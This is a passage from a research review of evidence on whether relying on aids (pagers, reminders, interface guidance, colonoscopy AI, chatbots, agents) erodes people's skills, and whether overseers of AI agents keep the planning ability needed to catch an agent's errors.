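A longer course may do more. Gracey and colleagues describe a trial that combined group training with text reminders (Tornås, Løvstad and colleagues, 2016, *Rehabilitation of Executive Functions in Patients with Chronic Acquired Brain Injury*). They report that it found better test scores, which lasted for six months. The trial did not test the reminders and the training separately, so the lasting improvement may have come entirely from the training.

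### Supplying the answer or prompting the work

A pager message about tablets and a text that reads "STOP" both interrupt the patient, but they leave different amounts of thinking to do. The patient only has to act on the pager message, whereas after the text they must still remember their goals, notice which one is slipping and decide what to do about it. An AI agent that delivers a finished plan supplies even more of the answer than the pager does.

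Aids that only prompt people to do the work themselves can still cause dependence. The child in Gorgan's example waited to be asked "What do you want?", even though the question contains no hint of the answer. People who rely on even a content-free cue to know when to stop and think may get out of the habit of deciding that for themselves. Gracey and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which occasional alerts did not improve performance on a test of attention, but reduced activity in a frontal region that helps to keep attention on a goal. The alerts may have done part of what that region normally does. But like the recordings of chatbot users, these scans cannot show how people performed afterwards without the aid.

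When an aid is taken away, people who relied on it for answers have to produce them themselves, and may have had no practice. Those who used it only as a prompt to think have been producing the answers all along and need only a new prompt, which a kitchen timer could provide. This is a reason to expect less harm from losing a content-free cue, but none of these trials compared the two kinds of aid by giving each to similar people and then taking it away.

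Supplying the answer also tends to help more while the prompts continue. Head-injury patients in the 2001 trial gained almost 25 points with their pagers, while people in the later trial gained 3.7 with the "STOP" texts. The comparison is loose because the people in the later trial were already achieving well over 80% of their intentions other than the phone calls, and had less room to improve.

Content-free cues also depend on what the person already remembers or knows. Gracey and colleagues excluded people whose memory was too poor to retain their intentions, since a reminder to review one's goals is useless to somebody who can't recall them. A beginner who has never planned a trip would similarly lack the knowledge needed to use such a cue. A message that says "stop and check the plan" might get an experienced traveller to wonder why every inn on the list is near a bus stop, but the beginner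 would check the list and find nothing wrong.

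## Whether findings from patients apply to healthy users

On average, patients who handed back a pager or a prompter finished at or above their baseline. To infer from this that AI agents won't harm healthy users, we would have to assume that healthy users have no more to lose than the patients had, that an agent takes over the same work as a pager, that the trials measured what an overseer needs, and that a few weeks of use has the same effect as years of it. All four assumptions are doubtful, though some of the doubts suggest that the clinical results overstate the risk to healthy users.

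### What the patients could lose

Patients had already lost much of the function before they got an aid, and practice was unlikely to bring it back. Memory problems can persist for years after a brain injury, and there is little evidence that repetitive drills restore the lost function (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022, *Memory rehabilitation*). Patients who relied on a pager therefore probably gave up little useful practice. In this respect, the clinical results understate the risk to a healthy traveller who lets an agent do the planning, because that traveller gives up practice that maintains a working skill.

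Findings from patients still provide some evidence about healthy users, because the patients had some ability to lose. Head-injury patients in the 2001 trial completed nearly half of their tasks unaided before they used a pager, and relying on it could have left them below that level. As a group they finished well above it, so the pager does not seem to have eroded the ability they still had.

For the same reason, some of the clinical losses overstate the risk to healthy users. The stroke patients lost their whole gain, and R.P. was missing doses again within a week. Healthy people who lose an aid can usually see what has gone wrong and put together a replacement, which takes executive function that many of the patients lacked.

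The trials are too reassuring because they differ from agent use in who writes the plan. Patients or carers decided what needed doing, even with PEAT, and the patients then did it themselves. Someone who asks an agent for a weekend in Gangneung neither lists the steps nor carries them out. This is probably the most serious of the four problems, because even larger and longer trials of the same kind would not show what happens when people stop making plans.

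A separate problem is that the trials counted completed tasks. A diary of these would not show a decline in planning or an improvement, for instance in a patient who stopped worrying about tablets and began to organise outings. The results are too reassuring only if someone treats the lack of data on planning as evidence of no harm.

A trial's length matters most if the harm builds up slowly. Suppose people who stop planning lose 1% of their skill each month. After seven weeks they would have lost less than 2%, which none of these trials could have detected. After five years they would have lost about 45%. Nobody knows the real rate, and the loss may well slow down or stop, but a short trial can't rule out a large loss over several years. R.P. used a pager for five years, but her case doesn't settle whether skill erodes, because the pager did things she could not manage without it. Short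 trials may also understate a pager's lasting benefit, since patients' routines may need more time to form.

### Healthy adults who set reminders

Experiments with healthy adults supply some of the missing evidence. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, review a series of experiments that use a simple computer task. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box on the screen in order, with exceptions such as dragging number 3 to the top. They can keep the exception in mind, or they can immediately move the 3 next to the top edge, so that its position reminds them later. In one study with a demanding version of the task, people forgot about 45% of the exceptions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

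Scarampi and Gilbert tested the later effects of using such reminders. In one experiment, earlier use made no difference to how well people remembered without them, at least in the short term. In another, some people had to use reminders and others had to rely on memory, and both groups tended to stick with their method once they could choose.

This is reassuring about memory but less so about oversight. A traveller who could still work out the route but no longer bothers is as likely to miss the inn as one who has forgotten how. The first traveller needs a reason to check, while the second needs practice.

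People also use reminders when they would do better without them. In a version of the task described by Gilbert and colleagues, participants earn ten points for each exception they remember unaided and fewer if they use reminders. Someone who remembers 55% unaided can expect 5.5 points per exception, so they would do worse with a reminder that guarantees five. People overuse reminders partly because they underestimate their own memory and, it seems, partly because they dislike the effort of remembering, since paying them for good performance reduced the bias without eliminating it. If people treat agents in the same way, they will delegate planning they could have done well themselves and so get less practice, whether or not the plan is better.

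Gilbert and colleagues consider fears about such tools overstated, partly because critics predict long-term harm from short-term evidence. They are right about the evidence, but the same objection applies to Scarampi and Gilbert's reassuring result, because people doing the circles task have to remember each exception for only seconds. Performance on the task has only a small correlation with whether people remember to visit a web page over the following week. Gilbert and colleagues' other argument, that somebody who refuses reminders to keep their memory fit will forget many things in the meantime, is harder to answer.

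### When a promised reminder does not come

People do worse without reminders when they had counted on having them. In *Great Expectations*, Peper and Ball (2025) gave two groups reminders for three rounds of a memory task and withheld them in the fourth. They warned one group of this before it memorised the material and told the other to expect reminders as usual. A third group never had reminders. Expecting a reminder reduced what people remembered unaided, apparently because they put less effort into memorising. The effect disappeared when the researchers made people process the material deeply. Both reminder groups had used reminders for three rounds, so the harm came from the expectation rather than the earlier use.

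In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) ran a similar test with 320 students, who had to decide whether strings of letters were words. If a particular word such as "dune" came up, they had to press the space bar and type the word paired with it. In the first session, two of the three groups had the pairs on the screen as reminders. Before the second, the researchers told one of these groups that the reminders would definitely appear and the other that there was a 50% chance. They then withheld the reminders from about half of each group.

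Students who were promised reminders that never came got 15% of the words right, against 29% for comparable students who had never had reminders. This is the closest result so far to a fall below baseline in healthy people, but the evidence is weak. The data are less than three times as likely if the promise did harm as if it made no difference, and Dupre and Ball call the result suggestive. Students told they had a 50% chance of reminders scored 21%, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups' scores, so it is too early to say that a little doubt about an aid protects people.

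The students' thoughts give stronger evidence that they had stopped keeping the task in mind. While the students waited for the words to come up, the researchers occasionally asked them what they were thinking about. In the second session, students with a firm promise were thinking about the words roughly 15% of the time, and students without reminders roughly 40%. Much of this gap arose because the students without reminders thought about the words more than they had in the first session, when the figure was under 30%. *The role of offloading intentions on future‑oriented thinking* (Dupre et al., 2023) reported an earlier experiment that found no difference in such thoughts, and the first session of the later experiment found none either. People may have to see an aid work before they stop keeping the task in mind.

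The students lacked knowledge of these particular word pairs, which they would probably have learned if they had known they would need them. Similarly, a traveller whose agent fails on the way to Gangneung may not know the name of the inn but still be able to plan a trip. Such gaps in knowledge still weaken oversight, because an overseer has to remember step two of a plan to notice that step nine contradicts it. People who trust the agent to keep track of the plan have less reason to learn it.

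Kelly and Risko (2019), in *The isolation effect when offloading memory*, found that people who unexpectedly lost access to an external record still remembered an item that stood out from the others, although their memory was worse overall. A hotel at ten times the price of the rest might stand out to a user in the same way, but an inn can't stand out if the agent has left it off the list.

### Pagers for people with HIV

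A study of HIV medication followed people for longer, and in daily life. The researchers chose participants because they were missing doses, not because they had a brain injury. According to Relias Media's *Internet paging system helps improve adherence*, a clinician entered each patient's drug schedule into a computer program, which sent messages to the patient's pager, such as a reminder to take a pill and not eat for two hours. The pill bottles recorded each opening, so the researchers didn't have to rely on patients remembering to keep a diary, but a patient who took out two doses at once would appear to have missed one.

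| Group | Baseline | Two weeks | Twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager | 55–57% | 70% | 64% |
| No pager | 55–57% | 56% | 52% |

Most of the pager group's fall from 70% to 64% had little to do with patients starting to ignore the pager, which they still had. Patients without one also got worse, by four points, so the pager group's lead shrank only from 14 points to 12. Even with the pager, patients were far from the 95% that their doctors were aiming for.

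Other results are mixed. In a University of Washington study reported by POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, neither pagers nor support from other patients significantly improved adherence. In a small six-week study that POZ also covered, personalised text messages worked better than a standard beeper. Reminders seem to help people with HIV less than they helped the head-injury patients. One likely reason is that people skip HIV drugs for reasons other than forgetting, such as side effects, which reminders don't address.

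These results show that an aid's benefit at two weeks can be a poor guide to its benefit at twelve. They provide little evidence about dependence, because they don't show what the patients could do once the pager was gone. The company behind the paging system folded in the dot-com crash, which illustrates how people can lose an aid by accident.

### Balls, boxes and greyed-out arrows

A series of experiments at Utrecht University studied planning itself. In *Can more help be worse?*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2004) gave 30 people a puzzle called Balls & Boxes, a disguised version of the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing problem. Players have to move five blue and five yellow balls from one side to the other in a dish that carries one to three balls at a time. Blue balls may never outnumber yellow ones, in the dish or among the balls left behind, unless there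 are no yellow ones there.

Loading two yellow balls first would break the rule, because it leaves three yellow and five blue. For half the players, the arrow for moving the dish turned grey whenever a move was illegal, and clicking on it did nothing. For the other half, the arrow always looked the same. When they tried an illegal move, they got a message that it was not possible, and had to undo it and work out why.

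The grey arrows only checked each move against the rules, so the player still had to plan the route. For example, the player could legally start with two blue balls or with one of each colour, and had to work out which would lead to a solution. An agent would plan the route too and present the player with the solved puzzle, with ten balls on the far side.

Everyone solved the puzzle nine times from different starting positions. The two groups solved a similar number of puzzles in a similar amount of time, and after about four attempts both were solving it quickly and in the fewest possible moves. Differences appeared when the researchers asked about the rules, and again when they invited seven people from each group back eight months later.

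| Measure | With grey arrows | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct statement of the crucial rule | 60% | 100% |
| Questions about particular positions, out of 7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Time to first solution after eight months (seconds) | 778 | 432 |
| Missionaries and cannibals puzzles solved in eight minutes, after eight months | 1.43 | 4.14 |

The last row tests transfer, because the puzzle looked different, ran in the opposite direction and had three of each character instead of five. Players who had worked out the legal moves for themselves solved almost three times as many as the other players. With fourteen people, though, one or two quick solvers could account for much of that. The difference in time reaches the 5% significance threshold on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the grey arrows could not have helped, but would not on the usual two-sided test.

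It is also unclear whether the second group learned more because they planned more or because they made more mistakes, since each illegal move taught them something about the rule. Either way, players with grey arrows missed something that helped the second group learn, and a user who only ever sees an agent's finished plan misses it too.

*The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2005) reports a second experiment, with 32 students, that replicated the difference in knowledge. Players without grey arrows correctly answered an average of 1.95 out of three questions about the rules, against 1.0 for players with them. The groups again did not differ in time or in the number of puzzles solved. The researchers also told half of each group to think hard and plan carefully, and the other half to go as fast as possible. The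 advice to plan seemed to help only the players without grey arrows, most clearly in the first and smallest puzzle. The researchers suspected that the arrows discouraged planning even in people who had been asked to plan. If so, on-screen advice may not be enough to fix oversight, but the difference in the advice's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant.

### Scheduling a conference

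Van Nimwegen and Burgos (2005), in *Performance in a planning task*, used a task closer to what people give to agents. Their 43 participants had to fit speakers into a conference timetable with three rooms, allowing for the length of each talk, the size of the audience and whether the speaker needed a projector. For some participants, clicking on a speaker highlighted in green every free slot that met that speaker's requirements. Choosing a green slot could still leave another speaker without a suitable one.

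People with green slots made more unnecessary moves, 4.27 on average against 2.46. They also started sooner, after 15 seconds instead of 20, and more often picked up a speaker and put them back. The researchers take all this as a sign of less planning. The unnecessary moves are the best evidence for that. The other two differences could have a simpler explanation. People who can see the legal slots don't need time to work them out, and they may have picked up speakers just to see the green slots. Everybody finished all five timetables, and total time did not differ, so the extra moves did little harm. They would have mattered more if each one had meant phoning a speaker.

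The green slots resemble an agent's shortlist of places to stay. Every place on the list meets the stated requirements, and a user who sees five acceptable options may be less likely to question whether those requirements were right.

The most relevant experiment on withdrawing guidance is van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp (2009), *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations*. People solved a series of problems with or without guidance, then switched to the other condition. Gaining guidance did not affect their efficiency, but losing it did. On a new task, people who had learned with guidance and then lost it did worst.

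People may do better with the aid when they are interrupted. The 2005 puzzle paper describes 1989 work by Larkin, which found that a good display helped people resume a problem after a break by showing all the steps they had already completed. Van Nimwegen and colleagues argue that this result depends on what is still on the screen when people return, and that their own knowledge matters more when nothing is. An agent that keeps a clear log is like Larkin's display, since its user can come back from lunch and see that the train is booked but the inn isn't. If the log disappears along with the agent, the user has to remember the plan.

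The same paper cites mixed findings from other researchers. Zhang found that problems get easier when more of the information is on display. O'Hara and Payne got people to plan more by making each move slower, and Svendsen's participants understood a puzzle better when moves took more effort. The last two studies support the general idea that convenience reduces planning, but they do not replicate the Utrecht results because they changed how slow or effortful each move was, not how much guidance people received. The main evidence on guidance comes from one research group, which tested a few dozen people at a time.

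### What carries over

The share of their gain that pager users kept does not carry over to agents. Patients rarely fell below their baseline, but that is little evidence about planning, which their aids mostly left to somebody else. The explanation for the gains is more likely to apply to agents than the gains themselves. Patients seem to have kept what the pager made them practise, and puzzle players learned less about the rule when the interface applied it for them. Both findings suggest that an agent's effect will depend on which parts of the work its user still does.

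The results with healthy people are more worrying for beginners than for experts. The puzzle players who had grey arrows all improved, and their loss was visible only in comparison with a group that had learned without the arrows. Someone who starts using an agent before planning a trip themselves is in much the same position. Experienced travellers are in a different position, and the reminder experiments reveal little about them because they tested memory over short periods rather than a skill built up over years. To find out whether such a skill declines, researchers need to study people who were good at a job before they handed part of it to a machine.

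## Skills of professionals and AI users when the aid is taken away

Pilots, doctors and accountants have handed parts of their work to machines, and researchers have studied how some of them perform without them. People who do badly without the aid may have lost a skill through lack of practice, may never have acquired it, or may still have it but try less hard.

As in the test for dependence, researchers need an earlier score to show that people have lost a skill, and a comparison with people who learned without the aid to show that the skill never formed. Low effort can also look like a lack of skill, but people who are just not trying should do better when they have a good reason to try. Hardly any studies check all of this, so most results have more than one possible explanation.

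### Planning a flight by hand

Before a flight in a small aircraft, the pilot works out the heading, ground speed, flight time and fuel needed. Software can do this, but pilots also learn to do it on the E6-B, a circular slide rule. In one experiment, researchers taught American students with no experience of these calculations to use the slide rule, training each student until they got everything right on a practice test.

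The students then had five sessions, two weeks apart, with six questions in each. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the middle three, some kept using it, some used a tablet app that did the calculations, and some alternated. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished.

| Method in the middle sessions | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session | Weeks since last using the slide rule |
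|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% | 2 |
| App and slide rule in turn | 12 | 83% | 47% | 4 |
| App | 16 | 77% | 37% | 8 |

Students who used the app lost 40 percentage points, while those who kept using the slide rule lost 20, a statistically significant difference. This 20-point difference probably overestimates the app's effect, because the app group happened to start higher and so had further to fall. The two groups' final scores differed by only 13 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

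The app group rated the last session as harder work than the first (5.7 against 4.4 on a scale that runs to 20), while the slide-rule group found it slightly easier. The app users were apparently trying but had forgotten how to do the task, so low effort doesn't explain the result well.

The experiment can't show whether the app itself did harm, because no group took eight weeks off. Students forgot more the longer they went without the slide rule, so the app may have done no harm beyond failing to give them practice. The result is still enough to support the premise that planning skill declines without practice, at least when people have only just learned the skill. It is weaker evidence about pilots who have planned flights for twenty years.

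The students also did only the arithmetic of planning. They received the figures for each leg of the flight and calculated the rest, without choosing a destination or deciding what needed doing. Six pilots whom the researchers interviewed separately thought the arithmetic mattered because people learned to estimate by doing it. They were happy to leave exact calculations to software, but they checked its answers against their own rough estimates.

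### What airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

The pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer) switched off, yet the group mostly kept to the right course, height and speed. The main exception was the hectic few minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual conditions.

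The 16 pilots had much more trouble without the flight management computer, which holds the route and steers the aircraft from one point to the next. All had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but four never set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the heading printed on the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

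The pilots still knew how to work the equipment. They made their serious errors when they failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. These tasks were the closest in the experiment to planning and monitoring, and the pilots performed worst on them.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots evidently found it easier to notice a problem than to work out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit and strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off.

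Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon, so these results don't show that skills declined. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating by beacon. The simulated copilot also carried out orders without offering advice, whereas a real one might have pointed at the chart.

An older study that Casner and colleagues describe does have a baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported in 1971 that they had trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Together the two studies are fair evidence that the mental side of flying fades faster than the physical side, which would put planning among the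 skills most at risk.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the system was on.

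The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months or so afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done on days when the AI was off. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

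This looks like the fall below baseline that the claim about agents predicts, and it happened to experts. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors doing nearly twice as many examinations may have searched less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each search took. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

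The drop was largest at the clinics that had started highest, as we would expect if part of it was regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Detection was also low when the doctors used AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although such systems have raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had also been using AI and may have got worse without it. That's possible, but busier clinics or different patients would explain the low figures both with and without AI, without any loss of skill.

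Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to spot an adenoma. They had decades of practice, they were still doing almost half their colonoscopies unaided, and only about three months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which would be a change in effort.

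In a letter published under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that doctors with a reliable detector may practise detection less and focus on other things, such as exposing every fold of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals maintain the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but nothing the Polish study measured improved while detection got worse. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

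### Two studies that found no decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study directly tested whether clinicians become worse at working without AI after using it. Two other studies are relevant, and neither found a decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through more than 5,000 colonoscopies, some before they had AI, some with it and some after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

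| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted estimate is compatible with a range from a small improvement to a fall of about five percentage points (from 28% to 23%). The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland.

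It was also a weak test of dependence for these six, because the AI didn't help them. Some doctors in the trial found its sound signal disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the experienced ones were reluctant to use it, which would have given them little chance to become dependent on it.

The less experienced doctors did benefit, and most of them were still learning. On average, they began the last phase about two years after their first colonoscopy in the study. They might have been expected to improve in that time anyway, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had not. The trial had no group that spent those two years without AI, so it can't show whether using AI reduced how much they learned. Several also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

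Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If a decline disappears once doctors stop using AI, it was probably due to habit or attention, because removing the AI would not by itself restore a lost skill.

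The other study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, doctors kept working both with and without AI, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for unrelated reasons, which could hide some harm. Still, only one study supports a decline and two provide evidence against it, so it is too early to treat the Polish result as established.

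### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm of nearly 1,000 people that keeps accounts for other companies. When a client buys a lorry, for example, the accountants spread its cost over several years. In Finland the amount in the accounts can differ from the amount on the tax return, and somebody has to track the difference. For years a program did this work almost without error. In 2015 the firm, wanting simpler computer systems, replaced the program with a general accounting system that left much of the work to people.

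An accountant who had done the job by hand before the software was introduced found that she had forgotten how. A colleague had never done it by hand, so she had no skill to lose. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a fuller account of the case, calls them Sue and Amy. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. Amy recalled often tuning out during training on new tax rules because the software would handle them.

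Before the switch, the accountants had a chance to say what the new system should do, but they couldn't give a full list because they didn't know everything the old system did. One of the steps they left out was allocating the differences between the two sets of figures. According to Sue, the people planning the system had taken this for a "luxury feature". Nobody did the allocations, and at least a year passed before anybody noticed that the balance sheets didn't match.

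Forgetting that a step exists is worse than forgetting how to do it, because the overseer then won't notice when it is missing. This is the same kind of error as the missing inn, made here by professionals who were legally responsible for the results.

They recovered by reading the regulations, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, comparing its past results with their own and writing manuals for each other. They also paid the program's maker for advice on the hardest cases. Their manager was angry about the decision to drop the program but thought they were now better able to question a wrong number.

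The evidence is thin in some ways. For follow-up interviews, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only three people who had worked with both systems, and nobody tested their skills before or after the switch. People don't remember very reliably how well they used to do a job, and those who resent a new system have a reason to stress how hard it is. The missing allocations are better evidence than these memories because they showed up in the accounts.

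### Learning with the aid from the start

Amy's situation is likely to become common, as people start jobs in which an AI system already does part of the work. This is easier to study than the loss of old skills, because researchers can teach beginners something new and decide at random who gets help.

Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). The pupils practised mathematics and then took an exam on the same material without any help. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had only their notes and textbook, but 17% lower in the exam. (These are relative differences. If the comparison group had averaged 30 marks in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 25.)

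In this case, the skill failed to form. Like the puzzle players with grey arrows, the pupils with the chatbot may well have improved but learned less than they would have without it.

A third group used a version of the chatbot that gave hints without revealing the answer. These pupils also did much better than the comparison group during practice, and about as well in the exam. The harm therefore seems to come from receiving the answer, not from using AI itself. Even so, the pupils' high practice scores were a poor guide to what they had learned.

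*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with adults in their own line of work. In it, 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, worked on tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. The assistant group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

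The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. The puzzle players who had to work out for themselves why a move was illegal may have learned the rule in the same way. Weak debugging skills are a problem for anyone who will later have to oversee an AI system's code.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding, or kept asking the assistant to fix errors, averaged below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, close to the average for programmers who had no assistant.

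The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so their results don't show that asking more questions would help others. Some of these groups also contained only two to four people. The Turkish experiment is better evidence on this point because the pupils who got hints were chosen at random.

Both experiments tested people soon after practice, so they don't show whether the gap would last. A programmer who uses the library every week may catch up, but one who lets an agent write all the code probably won't, because an agent gives them even fewer chances than the assistant did to ask why something works.

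### Trying less hard

A person who gives up early can look like one who lacks the skill. For example, a student might be able to solve eight out of ten problems if she spends ten minutes on each. If she gets used to receiving answers within seconds after a few weeks with a chatbot, and now gives up after three minutes, she may solve only four, even though she hasn't forgotten how to solve the others.

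*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper from April 2026, names both effects in its title. Giving up sooner would alone lower people's scores, so worse performance without AI is not enough to show that they have lost a skill. An experimenter could separate lost skill from lower persistence by paying for correct answers or making everyone spend the full ten minutes. If the difference in scores then disappears, the people still had the skill.

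Some evidence from medicine suggests that people look less hard when they have an aid or expect one. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. They also cite one in which people reading breast scans detected less when they expected support from AI. The students who stopped thinking about their word pairs once they were promised reminders behaved similarly.

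The airline pilots, by contrast, concentrated harder when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Casner and colleagues asked them every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the computer working and 5% of the time without it. Most of them still made mistakes when they navigated themselves, so lack of effort on the day is not a good explanation for those mistakes.

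Lack of effort over the preceding years might explain the pilots' navigation errors. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more of these errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variation. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped habitually following the flight while the computer navigated, and that their skills had faded as a result. If they are right, low effort while the aid is working leads to lost skill later. But with only 16 pilots and a single test, another possibility is that some people are more easily distracted and always made more mistakes.

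An overseer's lack of effort is easier to fix than lost skill, because effort can return immediately. A traveller who learns that the agent booked the wrong town last time will probably read the next plan properly. But people get few such reminders when agents rarely fail, and an overseer who doesn't look will miss even the errors they have the skill to catch.

### Planning handed to agents

No published study seems to have measured how well people plan on their own before and after months of leaving planning to an AI agent. The flight-planning experiment comes nearest, but it lasted about two months, used beginners and automated only their calculations. The colonoscopy studies followed experts for longer, but finding a growth on a screen is a different task from deciding what to do and in what order. The pupils and programmers in the other experiments used chatbots or assistants on tasks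 that somebody else had set.

Programmers would be good to study because many already use agents to plan and write whole changes to a program. An employer could have the agent plan one kind of change, such as database changes, while each programmer kept planning another, and randomly assign which kind each programmer kept. Every few months, everyone would plan one change of each kind without help. If their plans got worse only for the kind the agent had taken over, tiredness or a general loss of interest in the job could not explain the decline.

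## Whether catching an agent's errors requires the ability to plan

The claim's third premise is that catching errors takes the same skill as planning. If that is false, programmers who got worse at planning database changes might still catch an agent's mistakes in them. The premise is most convincing for missing steps, because a plan can look complete without them. A traveller has to know that feeding the cat belongs in the plan to notice that nobody is going to do it. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that a person has to assess each decision "as a task expert" to approve an agent's actions effectively.

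People may be able to catch an agent's errors without being able to plan. Diners who can't cook still know when food is bad. Checking can also be much easier than doing. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, even if it took half an hour to solve.

Both comparisons have limits. Diners judge a meal by eating it, while someone who approves a plan before it runs has only a description to judge. That may be good enough when a mistake is easy to undo, but a diner with a nut allergy needs to know about the peanut oil beforehand. A sudoku is easy to check because its rules fully define a correct solution. The conditions a traveller gives an agent may be incomplete, so a weekend away can meet all of them and still be bad.

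### Four kinds of error

Whether an overseer needs planning skill depends on what would expose the error.

| Kind of error | Example from a weekend trip | What exposes it | Does it take planning skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | The room costs more than the budget | Comparing the plan with the request | No, and software can often do it |
| Missing step | Nobody has arranged to feed the cat | Knowing what such a plan should contain, or a checklist | Usually, if there is no checklist |
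| Wrong goal | The agent finds the cheapest weekend for someone who wanted a restful one | Knowing what one wants | No |
| Bad assumption about the world | The agent relies on a ferry that often doesn't sail in winter | Knowing the place, or being stranded there | Often |

The inn is missing because of a bad assumption that guests will travel from the station by bus. The Finnish accountants overlooked a missing step that their records eventually exposed.

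Catching broken constraints does not require the ability to plan. Neither does catching wrong goals, since the traveller knows more about their own goals than any expert does. But they will only notice that a neat plan serves some other purpose if they have thought about what the weekend is for. Catching missing steps and bad assumptions plausibly does require the ability to plan, and these errors are also the hardest to spot in a well-written plan.

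### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Pilots faced a bad assumption of this kind in an experiment reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). Thirty airline pilots, who had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average, used a computer to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten sketched routes themselves, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools and also got a suggested route automatically at the start of each case.

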